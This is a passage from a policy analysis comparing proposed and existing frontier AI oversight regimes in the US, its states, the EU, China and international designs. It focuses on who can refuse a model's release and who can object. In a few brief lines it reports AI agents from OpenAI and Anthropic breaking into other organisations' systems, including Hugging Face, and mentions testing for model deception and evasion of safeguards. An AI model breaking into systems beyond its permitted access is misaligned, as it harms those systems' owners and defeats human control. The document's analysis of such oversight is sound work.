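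This last limit would make the power quite narrow. If the agency's scientists concluded that a model could help someone make a pathogen, but the developer and its evaluator both thought the safeguards were good enough, the agency could do nothing unless it found fault with the paperwork, the evaluator or the evaluator's access. There is a decent reason for the limit, since an official who can block any model on personal judgement can also punish a company for its politics. But the limit also makes the choice of evaluator very important, and Anthropic has left open how evaluators would be chosen.

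Khan describes Anthropic's approach as similar to that of the Federal Aviation Administration. The comparison slightly overstates how strict the plan is. An airline can't fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it, but a developer could release a model under Anthropic's plan without waiting for approval. Still, the developer would be in violation if the required evaluation did not happen on time. Under OpenAI's plan, a late evaluation has no consequences for the developer.

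Anthropic also treats state law differently. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the framework, the company asks for "surgical" preemption. It wants Congress to leave state law alone unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's plan, and then to displace only state rules on the functions that the federal law covers. A developer that obeyed the federal rules could still face claims under state law. People wronged by an automated system may benefit more from keeping access to a state legislature and a state court than from having a seat on a federal committee.

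The framework gives outsiders a small formal role. At least once a year, the agency would review which developers the rules should cover, with input from industry, academia, other parts of government and civil society. The woman who filters violent material for an AI company could presumably get a group to argue on her behalf that the revenue threshold is too high, but the review would not cover her working conditions. Anthropic addresses AI's effects on workers in a separate *Economic Policy Framework*, so it considers people who lose work to AI in its plans for sharing the gains, but not in those for deciding what may be released.

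### Hassabis and the FINRA model

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body overseen by the federal government. It could be a *self-regulatory organisation*, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. The AI industry would pay most of the cost, because the body would need expensive staff and a great deal of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

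The body would identify frontier models using regularly updated benchmarks rather than training compute. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, regardless of where it was developed or whether its parameters were public. If the risks became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

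In its later stage, this plan is closer to a licence than anything OpenAI or Anthropic proposed, because a model that failed could not lawfully go on sale. The body refusing it would get most of its money from the industry, so it matters a great deal who supervises that body.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment, so people outside the industry can object. Fortune (2026) noted that no other federal agency has express statutory power to delegate regulatory duties to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. Unless Congress gave another agency similar authority, an AI version of FINRA would therefore leave the SEC supervising tests of AI models for biological weapons risks.

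Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that rivals including Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. Lehane called Hassabis's ideas "thoughtful".

Hassabis wants every part of society to help answer how people will thrive when resources are plentiful, what values to live by and where people will find meaning. He writes that these questions should not be left "to technologists alone". But he doesn't mention a seat for the public on the body that would decide which models are safe enough to sell.

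The three plans compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks count | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; recursive self-improvement | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that worsens these | Cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas; deception and evasion of safeguards |
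| Who tests | CAISI before release; private assessors periodically | The developer and at least one independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Who pays | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire their auditors | Undecided; options include public money and a common industry fund | Mostly the industry |
| Who can stop a release | Only the developer | An agency or a court, under some options | The standards body, once passing becomes compulsory |
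| What a missed deadline means | The developer may release the model | No approval deadline, but a missing evaluation is a violation by the developer | Not specified |
| Whether state law survives | Not on the same frontier risks | Yes, unless Congress passes an equally strong law, and then mostly | Not specified |
| Role of the public or civil society | Elections and published reports | Input to the yearly review of which developers to cover | No reserved seat |

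### Five unresolved questions

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) responded in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at the government's standards agency. The three thought such a body, reporting to the SEC, could be a reasonable answer, but they saw unresolved questions about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

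Nguyen and colleagues compared the proposal's independence problem to that of credit ratings. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and public trust in the ratings collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to protect its independence by giving public members a majority on its board, but they can acquire conflicts of interest too. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore divide up the work. Only neutral funders would pay for writing the standards that define "safe", while the industry would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the testing, perhaps RAND, a research organisation that does classified work, alongside the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights. This is better than relying on the board, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Evaluators can only measure what their equipment allows,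 so whoever builds it will have some influence over the results.

An independent tester is also of little use if companies decide what it sees. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues propose tying several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to models that companies use only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access. They also propose funding scholarships and stable careers, because most of the people who can test frontier models already work in the private sector.

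National security has no real parallel in finance. FINRA examinations have never produced findings that were themselves security assets, but a test showing how a model could break into a power grid would be one. With early access to every frontier model, the body would become a prime target for spies. Working too closely with the intelligence agencies could turn it into a branch of them without their legal protections, while keeping too far away might mean the government learns of a dangerous capability from an adversary. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing unclassified ratings, giving detailed findings to the company in confidence, and classifying the most sensitive details. That seems sensible, but outsiders who wanted to challenge a decision would have little information beyond the rating.

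The measurement problem particularly weakens the final stage of Hassabis's proposal. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a developer may change a model the week after it is certified. Nguyen and colleagues would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and would state that early evaluations are provisional. If they are right about the science, a compulsory pass-or-fail test would be premature for some time.

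Their answer on legitimacy bears most directly on the exclusion objection. They expect the public to distrust a body that studies what companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They also doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept the judgement of an industry-funded American body. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations, and protect a budget for assessing effects on rights such as privacy. None of the three company plans includes either. The budget might well matter more than the seats, because it would fund studies of how models handle people's private information even if the board outvoted its public-interest members.

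### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, the three companies were going ahead on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Austin found that the companies were still building it in October.

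Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had wanted a federal supervisor. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 (2026) gives a fuller account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of The Information's reporting for a Chinese financial news site. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. On this account, the plan for federal supervision stalled partly because other large companies objected, not because the three companies set out to escape it.

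The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, or how it and CAISI would divide the work. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing. The companies also had not set out what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

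Without the SEC or an equivalent overseeing it, the new body resembles FINRA mainly in its funding and membership. No law would require a developer to join, or to stay after an unwelcome finding. The body's rules would not need outside approval or public comment. An industry body can probably start sooner than Congress can, and its testing methods might be useful to a government regulator later. But the regulator would then inherit standards written by three companies, and Khan's warning about industry benchmarks would apply more strongly than it did to OpenAI's plan for CAISI.

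李 lists six people the working group had discussed for senior posts, some of whom it had not yet approached: Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, who worked on technology policy for Presidents Trump and Biden; David Friedberg, an investor; and two possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI. Several of them know a great deal about testing models or about government, but none leads a trade union, a consumer group or a civil-rights organisation.

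Developers outside the founding group complained before the details were public. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails and said the argument was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. This is close to the objection that industry-designed rules exclude the people affected, but it comes from a competitor. The authority could satisfy him by admitting Cohere and the makers of open-weight models without giving content moderators or people living near data centres a say.

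### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump met technology executives for lunch at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, xAI founder Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang. The last two signed although they had opposed a new regulator.

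Trump posted the text of the voluntary pact on his social network, Truth Social. The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", have an "independent external auditor" check them, and create a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. They also promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

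An auditor who found serious faults would therefore report them to the company's own directors, who could decide whether to act. In the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He talked of appointing about ten people to watch over it and said he would name an official to oversee it after consulting the industry. At the same event, Amodei said the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

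Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing some of these things, or had promised to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California whom they interviewed, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, wanted legal liability and regulation. There was evidence for both sides that summer and autumn. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and a company that polices itself can't stop a release over a danger it has missed.

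Trump also spoke about the people who live near data centres. He said the executives had agreed to win over opponents by giving more money to local schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs, and he predicted that data centres would become "very popular". He suggested that companies would have to build them abroad or elsewhere if the opposition continued. School funding or lower electricity bills would benefit a town, but the president and the executives announced these measures on the residents' behalf, and residents who didn't want a data centre at all gained no new way to object.

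## What approval do governments already require?

In December 2026 no American law required a company to get approval before releasing a frontier model. Yet in June the federal government had forced two Anthropic models out of public use, and OpenAI had held back a model at the government's request. China has required approval for public chatbots since 2023. The European Union lets companies release models without prior approval but can require them to withdraw a model afterwards. Two useful points of comparison are whether an official can refuse approval and whether anyone outside the government and the company can see or challenge the decision.

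### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark to test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models".

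Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for the developers of these models. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The partners might be companies that run power grids or banks, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their systems.

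The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, not when the public does. The order sets no limit on the time between those two releases, so a participating developer could wait much longer than a month to release its model to the public. The developer couldn't enforce even the 30-day limit in court, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. It would miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis all list biological threats among the main risks in their plans. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the order provides no new money and leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Government scientists had tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's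 models before, under agreements that did not provide for making the results public.

The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This was the only legally safe course, since Mark and Scher had found no agency with a general power to restrict the release of frontier models. The order instructs federal officials, and a developer that ignored the framework would break no law. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "voluntary in form" but significant as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

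### The restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to both.

Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods and technical knowledge abroad without a licence. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. A company that sells to millions of people online can't easily tell which of them are foreign, which may explain why the export rule also cut off Americans' access to the models. This was a novel use of export controls, and the department had not made its reasoning clear. Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Secretary for the legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria behind the decision,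 according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

The department may have relied on the usual statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most export-control decisions from public comment and ordinary court review. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution, but it generally can't ask a judge to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

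The government had even less legal basis for delaying OpenAI's release. On 26 June the company previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request, and Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. No published rule required OpenAI to wait those 12 days. The voluntary framework didn't exist yet, and the agencies had until the start of August to design it.

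The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The companies that took part presumably knew what it required, but everyone else, including their smaller competitors, had to guess.

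The July approval ended the restriction on GPT-5.6. Anthropic introduced newer versions of its models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November, so the June controls did not keep it out of the market for long. The practice of seeking approval before release seems to have lasted, since Hashim and colleagues still described it as the administration's current approach in early December. The White House has also given the companies in its September accord until 31 December to hire outside auditors, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

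### Is this a licence?

Conner had already argued, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, even though no single step did. Officials were deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. Conner thinks OpenAI complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

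If a licence is permission without which an activity is unlawful, only the export controls come close to being one. Anthropic would have broken the law by carrying on as before, whereas OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request. The evidence that OpenAI acted out of fear is circumstantial. The request came two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, and OpenAI's public statement mentioned only its continuing work with the government. OpenAI may have wanted to protect its government contracts, or have agreed that a cautious launch was sensible. But a company about to release an expensive model doesn't need an explicit threat to feel pressure when the government has just restricted a competitor. "De facto licence" seems a fair description of how the request worked in practice, though a court might not recognise it as a licence.

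Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. A government that learns of a model with exceptional hacking abilities can hardly wait two years for Congress to act. But outsiders cannot tell whether the department acted on the evidence or on a grudge. Since February the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. Conner also imagines a president naming one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other party's. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but because the framework was secret, nobody could have checked.

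Ordinary licensing gives the applicant published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. The June restrictions gave officials most of the power of a licensing authority without these protections. It is therefore odd to consider having no licensing law more cautious than having one. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overturn them by vote.

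Government officials controlled the process, and its first target was one of the leading developers, so the complaint that companies write the rules applies poorly here. The complaint that affected people have no say applies much better, because a hospital technician worried about cyberattacks, or a small business that had come to depend on Fable, could not read the rules, let alone comment on them.

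### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had signed the June letter to the Commerce Secretary, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July that would write some of this into law. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license only evaluators. Developers would have to register, publish reports and submit to checks, but would not need anyone's approval to release a model.

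The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the total of 1.02 × 10^26 operations would make it a frontier model, if the compute for reinforcement learning includes the compute used to generate the attempts. A company that did reinforcement learning on another company's open-weight model would apparently have to count the original training too.

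Anyone who trains such a model must report on it at release and must tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Heavier duties apply to two tiers of developer, according to revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
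| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main additional duties | Register each year; publish a safety framework; hire an auditor each year to check compliance with it | All of these, plus continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

A developer enters a tier only if it exceeds both figures. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on research but sold almost nothing would therefore fall into neither tier, however capable its models were. If it kept those models to itself, it would have to file little more than incident reports with the government.

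The regulator could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from gradual expansion of the law. But as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and the regulator would need a new Act of Congress to cover them.

### Licensed evaluators

The bill calls the licensed evaluators *independent verification organizations*. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. Once licensed, it judges whether a very large developer's safety framework, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including the risk from models that the company uses only internally. The bill defines risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must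 cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and must involve weapons, crimes committed by the model itself or a loss of control.

The evaluator reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any faults, and the evaluator then has seven days to say whether that is enough. A developer could answer that it planned to do nothing, but it would then have an unfavourable opinion on file with the government and would have to publish a redacted version of the original assessment. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an evaluator, give it access or reply to it, but none for rejecting its advice. Regulations might add a duty to fix the faults.

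The government must withdraw an evaluator's licence if models it verified turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless the evaluator had spotted the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. This is a better incentive than Ball's collective punishment because it penalises the evaluator that made the mistake, not its other clients. The bill also protects evaluators, but not developers, from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. People could sue an evaluator only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard.

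Outsiders would have their best chance to influence the rules while the government is writing them, because the regulator must take public comments on its proposals. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the rulemaking power as "narrow" and lists three rules due within 180 days, covering minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of evaluators, and the changes to a model or framework that trigger new duties. If Mark and Scher's estimate of how long federal rules take is right, the regulator would either miss the deadline or cut short its consideration of the comments.

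A nurses' union could comment that evaluators should test how models behave in hospitals. The regulator could consider the comment, but would have little power to require such tests unless the union linked them to mass casualties or enormous property damage. Members of the public could also report safety incidents confidentially. The bill says the regulator "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review the public's.

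### The emergency power

The bill allows a refusal only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. IAPP's *A view from DC* described a June draft that relied entirely on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto, so the sponsors seem to have added this power during the summer.

After the Secretary issues a provisional order, the developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one only if the government shows adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it as often as new findings justify. Without a final order, the provisional one lapses after 45 days at most. While the provisional order is in force, the developer can go to court only with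 a constitutional claim. It can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would review whether the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and someone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

These are severe powers, but they come with protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The Secretary would have to give reasons, publish final orders with any necessary redactions, and notify Congress within three days of issuing any order. The bill would also make this procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official restricted a model on that ground in any other way. The government might avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as foreign policy,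 so the bill would not completely prevent a repeat of what happened in June.

The emergency power does not cover a serious risk that isn't imminent. If an evaluator found that a company's safeguards were deteriorating and might fail within two years, the evaluator could report this and the government could publicise it, but nobody could stop the next release on that basis.

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how little the bill provides for the office that would do this work. The bill includes the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in its list of definitions and gives the office no general budget. An understaffed regulator would probably rely heavily on information from evaluators, who depend on developers for their fees.

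### Rival bills

The House sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote and new language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

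Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three serious proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards. On 3 December, Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. It too would rely on independent evaluators.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government more direct control. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November, and Hashim and colleagues describe the draft that followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would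 be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so someone whose computer an AI agent had broken into could bring a claim without waiting for an official to act. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

The bills' approach to state law has also changed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan. None of the three December bills displaces stronger state laws. Congress had little time left to pass them, because bills expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027 and the sponsors would have to introduce them again.

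### The states

California, New York and Illinois require disclosure but give officials no general power to block a release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

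Outsiders can see more under these laws than under the federal framework of August, because companies must publish their frameworks and the legislatures passed the rules in public. It is harder for outsiders to challenge a company than to see what it discloses. In California, members of the public can report a safety incident, but only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the disclosure rules. Much depends on how officials interpret these laws. For that reason, in *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

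### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. The developer must also test the model, secure it against theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

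None of this requires approval, so a developer may release the model once it believes it has met its obligations. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore block a model only after its release, which helps little if the weights are already public.

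Anyone who thinks somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. Companies that build products on a model also have an express right to complain about the model's developer, though the Commission doesn't have to agree with them. A translator who has lost work to a model could complain that the developer failed to publish the required summary of its training data, but not that the model should never have gone on sale.

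### China

China has something much closer to a licence. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general chatbots. Although the process is called a filing, officials test the service, and the company can't launch it until the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts the application.

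China's tests are very different from those in the American bills. A 2024 document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Several of the risks are political, such as content that undermines state power. Others include discrimination, invasion of privacy and unfair competition, which the FRONTIER Act leaves out. The Chinese tests cover more of the harms that ordinary people encounter, but the state decides what counts as harm and uses the same procedure for censorship.

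The Chinese rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can train a model of any size, or use one internally, without this approval, so the regulator might never review a model that is dangerous because of what its developer could do with it in private. Users can report a service that breaks the rules. The administration publishes lists of approved services, but these don't include the reasons for approval or the names of unsuccessful applicants.

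### Who can refuse, and who can object

| | Can an official refuse? | What can an outsider see? | What can an outsider do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal practice since June 2026 | In effect, yes, through export controls and informal requests | Company statements and press reports; the framework is secret | Ask a member of Congress to inquire |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (not law) | Only for an imminent catastrophe | Proposed rules, redacted assessments and final orders | Comment on rules; report incidents |
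| California, New York and Illinois | No | Safety frameworks and other required disclosures | Report incidents, at least in California |
| European Union | Not before release; the Commission can require withdrawal | The law, the code and a summary of training data | Complain of a breach |
| China | Yes, for public services | The rules and lists of approved services | Report a service that breaks the rules |

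Officials have the most power to keep a model from the public in China and under the informal American practice, and in both cases outsiders learn little about why officials used that power. Officials could have the power to refuse a model without this secrecy. The July FRONTIER Act would let them suspend models, subject to written reasons, publication and review by a judge, although only the developer would get a hearing or an appeal. None of the systems gives people who neither build nor regulate AI a right to be heard before officials decide on a particular model.

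## What would an international regime look like, and which countries would have a say?

A country's licensing rules bind only the companies it can enforce them against. If American officials refused to license a dangerous model, a developer abroad could still train a similar one that posed much the same danger to Americans. Proposed solutions include an international agency that inspects developers, a system that certifies countries whose regulators meet a common standard, and a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use for training. None of these was in force by December 2026. The United Nations had a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI, but neither could make rules. The United States and China were holding their own talks.

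### An agency like the IAEA

Six days after Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, he and two colleagues called for "something like an IAEA" in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its AI counterpart would oversee every project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Altman and his colleagues also suggested that the agency might back a limit on how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year.

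This body would be stronger than the real IAEA, which can't license reactors or shut them down because those powers belong to national regulators. When the IAEA finds that a country has broken its commitments, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what to do.

OpenAI's proposal didn't specify who would join the agency, how members would vote or what would happen to a country that refused inspection. Companies could start by following the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. OpenAI wanted people around the world to "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", but admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this. Three years later, its blueprint gave the main oversight role to CAISI, a US government body.

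*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out four possible bodies. Three of its 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and one was an OpenAI contractor, so people with ties to the leading companies had a large part in the international designs as well as the national ones.

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on risks and benefits, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
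- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they did.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would obtain or build AI for societies that companies serve badly. Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries, is one model for it.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models that they need for safety work.

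Only the Governance Organization would make rules for developers. It could monitor lightly by having each country report on itself, as under the Paris climate agreement. It could check whether each country had adopted good regulations and was enforcing them, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. Or it could send inspectors to large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on. They also doubted that an international body could write standards as fast as the technology changed.

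The Collaborative could help recruit countries to the regime, because a country might accept inspections in return for access to advanced AI. But general-purpose models can also do harm, so distributing them widely might spread the dangers the Collaborative was supposed to contain.

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues propose in *International governance of civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation certify countries and leave them to regulate companies. Certified countries could ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Ho and colleagues, who include Trager, point to a precedent in aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification.

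If inspectors found Brazil's AI regulator too weak, a Brazilian company that sells accounting software built on a language model would lose its customers in every certified country until Brazil improved. The company would then have a strong reason to lobby for better regulation at home, without any international inspector having to enter its offices. The threat of losing foreign customers works less well against a developer that sells only in a large domestic market, and hardly at all against a secret military project. It could also punish a country for being poor. Brazil has experienced regulators in other fields, but a smaller country might fail certification simply because it could not hire anyone able to test a model. Ho and colleagues suggest financial and technical help for such countries.

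The certifiers would have to compare very different national systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all of the 20 jurisdictions addressed the same four functions in similar terms but had little else in common. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea define it by a property of the model and attach a numerical threshold. Certification can allow differences in form if regulators achieve the same results, but someone still has to decide what those results should be.

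*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a common template in which national AI safety institutes would become regulators that issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOPs. A cloud provider or data centre would need a compute licence if its equipment could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. A company building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which it would get automatically unless it significantly increased the model's capabilities.

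A hundred chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the limit for data centres, but they would have to run continuously for more than three years to train a model of 10^25 FLOPs. The compute licence would therefore cover many sites that could never train a frontier model on their own, presumably because a developer could rent several of them at once. Licensed sites would have to identify their customers and track their hardware.

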